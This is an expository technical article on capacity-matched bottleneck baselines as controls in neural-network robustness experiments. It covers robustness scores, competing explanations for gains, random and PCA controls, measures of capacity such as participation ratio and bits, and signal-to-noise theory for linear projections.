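# Capacity-Matched Bottleneck Baselines in Robustness Experiments

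## Why a robustness gain needs a control for compression

A capacity-matched bottleneck baseline is a control condition in experiments on neural networks. Researchers sometimes find that a network that passes its information through a small internal layer performs better under noise, under attack or on unfamiliar data than a network without one. The baseline is another network with an equally small layer in the same place, but that layer has learned nothing, or much less. If the baseline performs just as well as the original, compression was enough to produce the gain. If it performs worse, what the original layer learned becomes a more likely explanation, though there are usually others.

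A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "truck", through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that point. A bottleneck is a point where all information on a path must pass through a restricted representation, such as 16 numbers where the layer before it had 512. The readout is the part of the network that turns the bottleneck's values into the output.

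Suppose a research group trains two image classifiers. Network A feeds its 512 numbers straight to the readout. Network B has the same layers plus a learned bottleneck of 16 numbers. Both label 90% of ordinary images correctly, but when the group adds enough random noise to reduce A's accuracy to 60%, B still gets 75% right. B may have learned to keep what matters and discard the rest, in which case the gain comes from learned content, the specific information that training has put into the bottleneck. The gain may instead be a compression effect, a change in behaviour that any bottleneck of the same capacity would cause, whatever it had learned. Capacity is how much a bottleneck can carry, measured in this example by its width, the count of numbers.

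*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. Its networks train with the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB), a loss term that penalises information about the image unless it helps predict the label, so it restricts bits rather than width. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, these networks were "always substantially more robust" than an ordinary one against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes to cause mistakes. Stronger compression generally went with more robustness. The gain could come from compression, from learned content, or from something else.

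### Three scores for robustness

The size of B's advantage depends partly on the score. The simplest score is accuracy at a fixed noise level, as in the example above. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a well-known version, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each.

A noise threshold is the amount of noise needed to bring accuracy down to a stated value. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, set that value at 75%. The threshold is defined only for a network that starts above the stated value, and if accuracy never falls that far within the tested range, the experiment gives only a lower bound.

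The remaining score is the gap between clean accuracy (accuracy without noise, attack or distribution shift) and perturbed accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses it for models that handle both images and text. The gap can shrink because a network got better under noise or because it got worse without noise, and this has caused confusion before. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a gap-based score in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, and robustness appeared to decline from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to the more accurate ResNet family. By 2019 they described the change as negligible.

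The scores diverge in the results of *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which trains ResNet-18 classifiers with a method for corruption robustness, in four variants that use different similarity measures. The first two columns below give its accuracies in percent, and the other two are calculated from them. The last column is the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps, using a formula from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which divides perturbed accuracy minus chance by clean accuracy minus chance.

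| Variant | Clean | Corrupted | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.2 | 32.9 | 36.3 | 47.5 |
| SVCCA | 69.6 | 33.2 | 36.4 | 47.6 |
| CKA | 68.6 | 34.8 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| *l*₂ norm | 67.3 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 54.0 |
| *l*₁ norm | 67.4 | 36.8 | 30.6 | 54.5 |

The SVCCA variant does better than the baseline at the fixed level but worse on the gap. The differences are tiny, and I would conclude nothing from them except that the sign changes.

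The *l*₁ variant matters more. Its gap is 5.7 points narrower than the baseline's, but 1.8 of those points come from lower clean accuracy. The same distortion probably affects defended networks in general, since *VanillaBench* (2026) found that adversarially robust models had lower clean accuracy, on average, than every class of ordinary model it compared them with. A bottleneck that lowers clean accuracy will therefore tend to look better on the gap score than at a fixed noise level.

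### Five explanations for the same gain

If B does better on every score, one explanation is that it has fewer dimensions. Noise that disturbs the representation in 512 directions can reach B's readout through only 16, whatever those 16 represent. The signal shrinks too, so the net effect could help or hurt robustness. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff in simple linear networks that learn to remove noise. It shows that narrowing the bottleneck raises the systematic error (bias) and lowers the sensitivity to the particular training sample (variance). This means width matters, but the bottlenecks in the paper are trained, so the result doesn't show that an untrained bottleneck would do as well.

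B may instead have dropped low-variance directions. Across many images, a representation varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If noise is spread evenly across directions while the useful signal is mostly in the high-variance ones, cutting the rest removes more noise than signal. B could have learned to do this in training, but a routine calculation that uses no labels could do the same.

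Most authors hope that learned content explains the robustness gain. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) illustrate this explanation with a toy problem in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Each example has two features. The sign of the first always matches the label, and its values range from −10 to 10. The sign of the second matches the label 90% of the time, and its values range from −1 to 1. An ideal bottleneck would pass on one bit, the sign of the first feature, and an attacker would usually need a large change to flip it. The bottleneck network they trained also relied on the second feature, and shifting that feature by 1 was enough to hurt its performance. So a bottleneck may not learn to keep the robust content even when it has the capacity to.

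The gain may also be a side effect of training. B often comes with an extra loss term, extra inputs or extra parameters, and any of these could make a network more robust. In *Compressive Visual Representations*, Lee, Arnab and colleagues (2021) avoided extra parameters when they added compression to SimCLR, a method that learns by matching two altered views of the same image. But they did add a loss term, which pushes the encodings of the two views together. By their analysis, this should make the encoder smoother near the training images, meaning that its output changes less when its input changes a little, although they stress that the mathematics does not guarantee it. Because the same term encourages both smoothness and compression, switching it on and off cannot separate their effects. Inserting a bottleneck can also disrupt training. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018)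 found that a built-in low-rank layer often made training very unstable.

Finally, the measurement may overstate robustness. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. A network with uninformative gradients defeats such an attack even though damaging inputs exist nearby. This is called gradient obfuscation. Korshunova and colleagues compared bottleneck networks with a plain network with the same overall structure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The bottleneck networks did far better against a one-step attack. Some stayed above 10% accuracy even when the attacker could change each pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn every image solid grey and should have reduced any classifier to guessing. Under a 40-step attack with a smaller limit on pixel changes, their accuracy fell to zero as the number of random starting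 points increased.

Their CIFAR-10 results were less clear-cut. Under the strongest attacks, the plain networks fell to zero accuracy while some CEB networks did not. The best CEB network scored 15.8%, but results varied widely between training runs, and the authors called their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help at all. The usual checks for obfuscation can also miss it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) traced the apparent robustness of a noise-injection defence to obfuscation even though the defence had passed a five-point checklist. Random noise raises a different problem. If the group adds the same amount of noise to an internal layer of each network, the network with larger values in that layer is affected less simply because the noise is smaller relative to those values.

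### What a matched bottleneck can rule out

All five explanations predict that B will beat A, so comparing A with B cannot distinguish between them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a proposed method usually combines several components, and that its headline number does not show which one produced the gain. The standard remedy is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures what changes.

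Let network C have a bottleneck of the same capacity as B's, in the same place, but without B's learned content. If *R* is any of the robustness scores, then

$$R_B - R_A = (R_C - R_A) + (R_B - R_C).$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of compression, and the second is what B adds beyond it. If B and C have the same width, fewer dimensions cannot explain the second bracket. Ruling out the other explanations requires further conditions. Unless C discards the same low-variance directions as B, the removal of those directions could still explain the second bracket. A side effect of training could also explain it if C does not train with the same extra loss, inputs and parameters as B. A measurement flaw cancels only if it affects both networks equally, so gradient obfuscation caused by B's random sampling would not cancel if C does no sampling.

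Three types of control supply a C or a substitute for one. A random-projection baseline replaces the learned bottleneck with a fixed random linear map of the same output width. A principal component analysis (PCA) baseline keeps the *k* directions of greatest variance and ignores the labels. Permutation and noise ablations keep the trained network but feed its readout the bottleneck values of a different example or random numbers, respectively.

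Two experiments that measured outcomes other than robustness show that such a control can perform much worse than a learned projection or about as well. In a retrieval task, *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) found that random and PCA projections left a decoy among the top ten results in 53–97% of cases, while a learned projection of the same size never did, so the improvement seems to have come entirely from the learned content. In image classification, *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* (2025) reports 81.20% accuracy for a random projection to 512 dimensions and 80.56% for a learned one that started from the same values, so learning seems to have contributed nothing there.

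A badly built control can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to compression. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning agents that have no bottleneck, a fixed one or a trained one. On a simulated humanoid, a fixed random map with Gaussian entries made the size of the features explode and hurt performance, while a fixed map of the same width, 8, with perpendicular, unit-length directions learned reliably. If the Gaussian map had been the only control, a trained bottleneck would have looked better than it should. A control can also make a trained bottleneck look worse than it should. If the layers before a fixed map keep training, they can learn to put useful information into the directions that the map keeps, which gives the control some learned content.

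### Replacing a bottleneck and damaging one

Random-projection and PCA baselines usually replace the bottleneck and fit a readout to the substitute, to test whether the gain depends on what B's bottleneck learned. Permutation and noise ablations corrupt the bottleneck's values in the trained network B at test time and leave the readout unchanged, which tests whether the readout uses the learned content. A readout may depend heavily on content that brought no gain, because it was trained on those values and has no other input when they are corrupted.

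Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how far the loss from altering a component can differ from the benefit of having it. They studied prediction from tables of data, not robustness, and the component was knowledge about the columns. They call the loss content sensitivity and the benefit, compared with a suitable reference that lacks the knowledge, predictive utility. The difference between the two is the harm that the alteration itself does. On one credit dataset, shuffling the column names lowered a language model's score by 0.066 (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet the correct names scored 0.003 below neutral placeholders. On a banking dataset, content sensitivity understated the benefit of the correct names, which scored 0.032 below shuffled names but 0.089 above placeholders.

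The type of damage also matters. Using data from 120 river basins, Sheem and colleagues found that reversing the direction of known relations between variables caused a loss of 0.144, while random directions caused a loss of only 0.002. The measured utility of the relations was zero throughout (confidence interval ±0.001).

One reason for such misleading losses is extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also takes gender as an input forces the model to make predictions about pregnant men. Its training data contained none, so its errors on them are poor evidence of how useful the variable was. In their simulations with random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked two strongly correlated inputs above three others with the same true effect. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the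 same criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Shuffling a bottleneck's values can also force extrapolation whenever the readout receives information by another path, because the shuffled values then conflict with the rest of its input.

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling the variable and then training again, which amounts to replacement.

 

According to Sheem and colleagues, a suitable control removes the tested component, preserves everything else the model receives, and leaves the model and its training procedure unchanged. They audited 25 published comparisons and found 18 explicit claims that some piece of knowledge improved prediction. Only one of the 18 had a control that clearly met all three conditions. Eleven failed at least one, and the other six couldn't be judged from the published descriptions. Setting a bottleneck's values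 to zero would also fail at least one condition if the readout never received zeros during training.

The answer also depends on what the rest of the network can recover. In a controlled benchmark, giving a model a known relation between variables reduced its error by 0.002 when it could recompute the relation from its other inputs, and by 0.242 when the experimenters removed those inputs. The difference grew mainly because the error of the model without the relation rose from 0.710 to 0.983, while the error of the model with it rose only from 0.708 to 0.741. A replacement that leaves B's robustness intact may therefore mean that the learned content was unused, or that the retrained network recovered the same information from another source.

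## What it means for two bottlenecks to have the same capacity

The comparison between networks B and C works only if their bottlenecks have the same capacity, but different measures of capacity often give conflicting results. Two bottlenecks of equal width can carry very different numbers of bits, and two with the same effective dimensionality can differ tenfold in width. If a researcher matches the bottlenecks on one measure, they can still differ on the others, and any of those differences could explain a difference in robustness.

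### Width

Width is the easiest measure to match because the researcher sets it directly, but it only puts an upper limit on how many directions a representation can use. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a small language model eight times with an internal width of 768, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The early layers had 98 to 107 effective dimensions, by the participation ratio defined below, in the five runs that converged and 30 to 46 in the three that didn't.

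The difference between a bottleneck's width and the number of dimensions it uses can be much larger. A 64-number bottleneck in Phua's agents has only about two effective dimensions. A random projection to 64 numbers will usually have many more than two if the layer before it varies in many directions. If the random projection were less robust than the learned bottleneck, its extra dimensions might be the reason.

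### Effective dimensionality

The variance along the *i*-th direction that PCA finds is an eigenvalue, λ<sub>i</sub>, of the representation's covariance matrix. One way to turn the list of eigenvalues into a single number is to count directions, from the largest down, until they hold 90% or 95% of the total variance. Another is the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

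PR equals *k* when *k* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. PR never exceeds the rank, the number of directions with nonzero variance, but can be far below it. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) gives the example of a rank-10 model whose first two directions hold 95% of the variance, and puts its effective dimensionality close to two.

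A representation with one eigenvalue of 10 and ten eigenvalues of 1 shows how far two measures can differ. The eigenvalues add up to 20 and their squares to 110, so PR is 400/110, or about 3.6. Reaching 95% of the variance, 19 out of 20, takes ten components, the large one and nine of the small ones. So a PCA baseline "matched to effective dimensionality" could keep four components, with 65% of the variance, or ten, with 95%.

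The two measures can be much further apart in practice. In *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed both for image encoders that output 512 numbers. They ran CLIP, a general encoder, on ordinary photographs. CT-CLIP is an encoder for three-dimensional medical scans. Pooling merges values from different parts of a scan by taking their average or maximum.

| Encoder | Components for 90% | Components for 95% | PR |
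|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 243 | 322 | 64.4 |
| CT-CLIP, average pooling | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| CT-CLIP, max pooling | 110 | 181 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuned CT-CLIP, max pooling | 2.5 | 41 | 1.3 |

For CT-CLIP with max pooling, a baseline matched on PR would keep 7 components, while one matched on 95% of the variance would keep 181. For the fine-tuned version, raising the variance threshold from 90% to 95% increases the count from two or three to about 41.

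Liang and colleagues regard the long tail of small eigenvalues as mostly noise. PR fits that view because squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones most of the weight. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) both note that the entropy-based effective rank is more sensitive to the tail. This measure is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total. For the example of one eigenvalue of 10 and ten of 1, it is 6.3, which falls between the values from the other two measures.

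None of these measures reflects how useful a direction is. Liang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect 18 abnormalities from CT-CLIP's output. The classifiers averaged 0.552 when given only the top two components, barely above the chance level of 0.5, and 0.746 when given the lower half of the components. This experiment measured decodability, not robustness, but it means a PCA baseline could match B's effective dimensionality and still lose most of what the task requires.

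### What moves the estimate

PR also depends on whether the researcher centres the data by subtracting the mean. The formula assumes that this has been done, since otherwise the mean itself counts as a direction. Suppose that the average representation in the worked example has a squared length of 100, in a direction of its own. Without centring, PR falls from 3.6 to 1.4. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports smaller differences between conditions without centring, for the same reason.

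Scaling can change PR just as much. Multiplying every value by the same constant leaves PR unchanged, but dividing each unit by its own standard deviation changes it. If the eleven directions in the example are eleven separate units, standardising gives them all a variance of 1 and raises PR from 3.6 to 11. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) standardised 15 survey answers before computing PR because total variance differed between the human respondents and the language models it compared. Standardising makes sense for survey scales, but in a bottleneck that will receive noise of a fixed size, it hides differences in scale that partly determine robustness.

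Small samples push PR down. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for a sample of *P* examples and *Q* units:

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}.$$

In an artificial network the researcher can normally record every unit, so the bias in the estimated PR depends mainly on the number of examples. With 100 examples, a true PR of 50 is estimated as about 33 and a true PR of 200 as about 67, so a fourfold difference between two layers looks twofold. With 1,000 examples, the estimates are about 48 and 167. The rule assumes large samples and a large true PR, but it suggests that the bias is small for bottlenecks with only a few effective dimensions.

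The bias arises because the standard calculation includes products in which the same example or unit appears twice. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over distinct examples and distinct units. On artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, their estimator came close to the right value over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on Llama 3, a language model whose layers have 4,096 units, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the standard estimate was much too low, although it preserved the overall rise and fall of dimensionality across layers. A small sample may therefore be good enough for ranking layers but not for choosing how many components a PCA baseline should keep.

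Chun and colleagues handle noisy measurements by recording the same inputs twice and combining values across the two recordings, so that independent noise averages out. This method would suit a bottleneck that samples its values at random.

PR and the variance counts both measure straight directions, so they can overstate the dimensionality of a curved representation. Points spread evenly around a circle have a PR of 2, although the angle alone is enough to locate each one. Estimators of intrinsic dimension are designed to give 1 in this case. TwoNN, for instance, compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Such estimators perform poorly on noisy data. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimensionality of noisy artificial data. In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) found that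 under noise, estimates from TwoNN and the older Levina–Bickel method tended to follow the number of observed variables instead of the number of hidden variables behind them.

A linear measure of dimension is a fairer basis than intrinsic dimension for choosing how many components a PCA baseline keeps, because PCA can only keep straight directions. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one, but keeping one component maps pairs of different points onto the same value, so even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension would be the wrong target.

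### Capacity in bits

A count of dimensions leaves out how finely the readout can distinguish values along each one. Without noise, that precision has no limit. A single real number could take a different value for each of 50,000 training images, and a flexible enough readout could map each value to the correct label. The number would then carry log₂(50,000), or about 15.6, bits, and adding more dimensions would not increase the total.

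*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the information any deterministic network's output carries about its input is infinite when both are continuous. Published figures for the bits in an ordinary hidden layer therefore need careful interpretation. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, review studies that appeared to show information rising and falling during training. Those studies had sorted the activations into bins, and the changes came from the binning. The binned figure actually tracked how tightly the representations cluster.

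Rounding a bottleneck's values or adding noise to them makes the information they carry finite, and *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) recommends doing one or the other. The rounding in ordinary hardware hardly limits this information, since sixteen numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 256 bits, while identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits.

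Noise is a tighter limit. If the signal in one dimension is Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian and independent of it, that dimension carries

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR}) \text{ bits},$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Independent dimensions add up. Two dimensions at an SNR of 1000 carry about 10 bits, and eight dimensions at an SNR of 1 carry 4, so the bottleneck with a quarter of the width has more than twice the capacity.

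With a noise variance of 1 in every direction, the formula gives about 3.2 bits for the four-component PCA baseline in the worked example and about 6.2 bits for the ten-component one.

Matching on bits also has a drawback in robustness experiments, because the test changes the noise. Two dimensions at an SNR of 15 and eight dimensions at an SNR of 1 both carry 4 bits. If the noise variance rises tenfold, the two dimensions carry 1.3 bits and the eight carry 0.55. A control that matches B at the training noise level can therefore have far less capacity than B at the test level, regardless of what either has learned.

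The number of bits can also change while the number of dimensions a task needs stays the same. Gulati and colleagues generated pairs of observations, each with 500 variables produced from four hidden ones. They widened a learned bottleneck until the estimated information between the paired observations stopped rising, which happened at a width of four. Adding noise to the observations lowered the information, but it still stopped rising at a width of four throughout the range of noise they tested.

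### Variational bottlenecks

Variational bottlenecks limit bits directly. The encoder turns each input *x* into a small Gaussian cloud, and the readout receives a random point *t* from it. Training adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the cloud *p(t|x)* and a fixed reference distribution *r(t)*, often a standard Gaussian. Averaged over inputs, the penalty is

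$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(t|x)\,\|\,r(t)\big) = I(X;T) + D_{KL}\big(p(t)\,\|\,r(t)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the information that the bottleneck carries about the input. The second term cannot be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on that information. Two networks with equal penalties may therefore carry different amounts. The formula does not include width, and a unit whose distribution is the same for every input adds to the width without carrying any information about the input.

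Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe an MNIST experiment in which the bottleneck always had two numbers. As the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 1, the clouds of encodings grew relative to the distances between them, and the classes began to overlap. Past a critical weight, the encoding collapsed and lost most of the information about the class. A random projection to two numbers would have the same width as all of these networks, but it would carry a comparable number of bits only if the researcher added a suitable amount of noise. Variational bottlenecks often resist attacks better than ordinary networks, and a control matched only on width cannot show whether the limit on bits is responsible.

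When the input and the target are jointly Gaussian, the bottleneck problem has an exact solution, in which the limit on bits also determines the number of dimensions. The optimal bottleneck uses a few noisy linear directions. As the weight on keeping information about the target increases, the number of bits rises smoothly, while the number of directions increases by one at each critical value. A bottleneck with fewer directions than the optimum can carry the same number of bits about the input, but fewer of them concern the target.

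Two bottlenecks that carry the same number of bits can keep different information. Kolchinsky and colleagues consider tasks in which every input has exactly one correct label. In these tasks, a bottleneck that passes on the label for a random fraction of examples, and a constant for the rest, is optimal by the usual information criterion. So is a bottleneck that always merges certain classes and keeps the others apart. Even when the two carry the same number of bits, their errors would fall on different examples, and there is no reason to expect them to react to noise in the same way.

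### Parameters and the readout

A learned linear bottleneck from 512 numbers to 16 has 8,192 trainable weights, while a fixed random projection of the same shape has none. A researcher could match the total number of trainable weights by enlarging another layer in the network with the fixed projection, but then the two networks would differ in that layer too.

The number of trainable weights is also a poor guide to what a network can learn. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* proves that if the last layer before a fixed orthogonal bottleneck keeps training, gradient descent changes the combined map of that layer and the bottleneck exactly as it would change a trainable layer with the same width and starting values. So C can still learn through the layers before its projection, despite having fewer trainable weights, unless the researcher freezes those layers.

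Narrowing a bottleneck also shrinks the readout. A linear readout for ten classes has 5,120 weights if it receives 512 numbers and 160 if it receives 16. If B and C have the same width, their readouts are the same size. Readout size still differs when either is compared with A, or when C has a different width from B because the researcher matched it on effective dimensionality.

Readouts of equal size may not suit their bottlenecks equally well. B's bottleneck and readout were trained together, so the bottleneck's content is probably in a form that the readout can use. A random projection may preserve the same information in a form that a simple readout cannot extract. Gulati and colleagues found a related tradeoff between the width of the bottleneck and the flexibility of the function that scores pairs of compressed observations. On a task with eight clusters and a single hidden variable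 on each side, a small neural network needed a bottleneck of width one, while a dot product needed a considerably wider one to capture the same information.

Changing the readout while keeping its input fixed is a reasonable check. Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026) did this in *When Are Predictions Enough?* with frozen detectors of fake images, tested on image generators not used to train the combined system's readout. Using the detectors' internal features worked better than using their final predictions. A readout with about 3.5 million parameters showed no clear improvement over a linear one with about 10,000. This suggests that the gain came from the information in the features, although the two readouts were also regularised differently. The same check on B and C would show whether C performs poorly because its bottleneck lacks the information or because a small readout cannot extract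 it.

### Matching on width or on clean accuracy

No control can match B on everything, so in practice the main choice is between matching its width and matching its clean accuracy. A random projection usually has to be wider than a learned one to reach the same clean accuracy, so it usually can't match both. The invented results below show the difference this choice makes.

| Bottleneck | Width | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under noise (%) |
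|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (B) | 16 | 90 | 75 |
| Random | 16 | 80 | 66 |
| Random, wider | 64 | 90 | 70 |

At equal width, B is 9 points ahead of the random projection under noise, but it was already 10 points ahead without noise. On the gap score, the random projection does slightly better, since it loses 14 points and B loses 15. This comparison tests whether 16 learned numbers are more useful under noise than 16 unlearned ones, but it does not separate resistance to noise from being better at the task. Noise thresholds have the same problem, because a control that starts at 80% has only 5 points to lose before it reaches 75%, while B has 15.

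At equal clean accuracy, B is 5 points ahead on both scores. This comparison shows whether noise damages the learned bottleneck less than an unlearned one that performs the task equally well. But the control is now four times as wide, so B's narrower channel might explain the 5 points, and the difference between the control and network A no longer estimates the effect of compressing to 16 numbers. Setting a minimum for clean performance is weaker than either kind of matching. Phua kept only agents that reproduced more than 95% of a reference solver's actions, which removes badly trained networks, but the remaining ones can still differ in clean performance.

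Testing the random projection at several widths provides both comparisons. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* did this for fixed projections in reinforcement learning, and performance usually matched that of the network without a bottleneck once the width passed a small, task-dependent threshold. Those experiments measured ordinary performance, not robustness, but they suggest that an accuracy-matched control need not always be much wider than B. If B beats the control of equal width and only ties with the control of equal clean accuracy, training has made B's 16 numbers more useful for the task, but the experiment gives no evidence that noise does less damage to what B learned.

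## What theory predicts for random, PCA and learned projections

When a bottleneck is linear and the noise is simple, a researcher can calculate before training anything how a random or PCA baseline should behave. The two should perform very differently under noise, even where they would perform equally well without it.

### Signal and noise through a linear bottleneck

Suppose the layer before the bottleneck has *D* dimensions. The signal occupies *r* of those dimensions and has total power *S*, meaning its average squared length. Each dimension also has independent noise of variance *v*, so the total noise power is *Dv* and the signal-to-noise ratio without a bottleneck is *S*/(*Dv*).

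Now project onto *k* random directions that are perpendicular and have unit length. If a fixed vector turns to a random orientation, its *D* squared coordinates all have the same average, and they add up to its squared length. Any *k* of them therefore hold *k*/*D* of the squared length on average, a result that *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) sets as an exercise. So the signal power falls to *kS*/*D*. The noise has variance *v* in each of the *k* remaining directions, so its power falls to *kv*. The ratio is

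$$\frac{(k/D)\,S}{kv} = \frac{S}{Dv},$$

the same as before, because the projection removes equal fractions of signal and noise.

PCA ranks directions by variance. The signal directions contain signal plus noise and the others contain only noise, so with enough examples the top *k* components include the whole signal, provided that *k* is at least *r*. The signal power stays at *S* while the noise power falls to *kv*:

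$$\frac{S}{kv} = \frac{D}{k}\cdot\frac{S}{Dv}.$$

With *D* = 64, *k* = *r* = 4, *S* = 64 and *v* = 1, PCA improves the ratio sixteenfold and the random projection doesn't improve it.

| Bottleneck | Signal power | Noise power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Random, 4 dimensions | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| PCA, 4 dimensions | 64 | 4 | 16 |

The choice of *k* matters for PCA. Keeping eight components lets in more noise and halves the ratio to 8. If the signal is spread evenly over its four directions, keeping only two leaves the ratio at 16 but discards half the signal. No other linear projection can exceed 16 in this case, so a learned one can at best match PCA. A learned bottleneck could therefore have a ratio 16 times that of a random projection without learning anything from the labels.

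*Spectral Approaches to Nearest Neighbor Search* (2014) analyses noisy points near a low-dimensional subspace and shows that PCA typically recovers most of the signal. The lower bound on how much PCA recovers holds only on average across points, so individual points can lose more.

The random projection's ratio of 1 is an average over draws. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every $p$-energy* (2026) proves, as a step in an unrelated geometric problem, that the share of a fixed direction's squared length that survives follows a Beta(*k*/2, (*D* − *k*)/2) distribution. Its variance, which *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* writes out, is

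$$\frac{k(D-k)}{D^2(D/2+1)}.$$

In the example, the mean share is 1/16, but about one draw in four keeps less than half of that and about one in twelve keeps more than double. If the signal is spread evenly over four directions, the share kept varies about half as much, because the four shares partly average out. Even then, a single random projection can be far from the prediction. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) averaged their random baseline over 20 draws. In the example, that would reduce the standard error for a signal in one direction to about 15% of the mean.

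The calculation covers only linear maps to fewer dimensions, so it does not apply to the method in *Bioinspired random projections for robust, sparse classification* (Dekoninck Bruhin and Davies, 2022). That method maps the data randomly to many more dimensions, then applies a nonlinear step that sets all but the largest values to zero. The paper reports better accuracy under noise in classifying music by genre.

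### Which readouts benefit

PCA doesn't help every network. A linear readout that receives all 64 dimensions and has the best possible weights already has zero weight in the 60 directions without signal. Noise in those directions never affects its output, so PCA brings no further gain.

Readouts get this gain if they have nonzero weights in the empty directions, and training on clean data can easily leave such weights. If clean representations have no component along a direction, gradient descent on a linear readout never changes the weight there unless the training also penalises large weights. The random starting value therefore remains when noise appears at test time.

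Suppose two classes have centres at +2 and −2 along one of 64 directions, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The best full-width readout labels 97.7% of examples correctly. A readout with weight 1 along the class direction and 0.3 along each of the other 63 has an output noise variance of 6.67, the sum of its squared weights, and is 78% accurate. PCA with four components keeps the class direction and three directions that don't separate the classes. With the same weights, the noise variance falls to 1.27 and accuracy rises to 96%. A random projection to four dimensions that keeps the average share (4/64) of the squared distance between the centres moves them to +0.5 and −0.5, and even the best readout is then only 69% accurate.

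Suppose that B learns to keep the same four directions as PCA and beats the full-width network A by 18 points. With the random projection as the control C, the compression effect is −9 points and B's remaining advantage is +27, which is more than the whole gain. But PCA does as well as B without labels, so none of the 27 points is evidence that B has learned anything about the task, although they would look like such evidence without the PCA baseline.

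Image classifiers do seem to respond to directions they don't need. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) showed that an attacker can fool ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) by changing images only along low-variance directions that contribute nothing to accuracy.

A shortage of training examples can also leave a full-width readout with bad weights, and a random projection may help. In *Structure discovery in PAC-learning by random projections*, Kabán and Reeve (2024) construct a task in which every example has one component on a shared axis, which gives the label, and one on an axis of its own. With 1,001 dimensions and 100 training examples, some linear classifier gets every training example right and at least 90% of all cases wrong. It can put large weights on the individual axes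 that appeared in training and a weight of the wrong sign on the shared axis. After a random projection to a suitable width, any classifier that minimises training error has an error bound that does not depend on the original number of dimensions. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training would find the bad classifier, but it shows a way compression can help without any learned content, which the signal-to-noise calculation does not account for.

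A higher signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee better results on other measures either. *On the reconstruction accuracy of multi-coil MRI with orthogonal projections* (2019) compressed 32-channel scan data. On simulated scans, compression to four channels had both the highest signal-to-noise ratio and the largest reconstruction error of the PCA compressions, and some random projections always had lower error than PCA.

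### Why random projections keep clean accuracy

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why random projections often make strong baselines for accuracy. For any *n* points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a map *f* to *m* dimensions, with *m* proportional to (log *n*)/ε², such that

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 \le \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2$$

for every pair of points *x* and *y*. The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in this condition on *m*.

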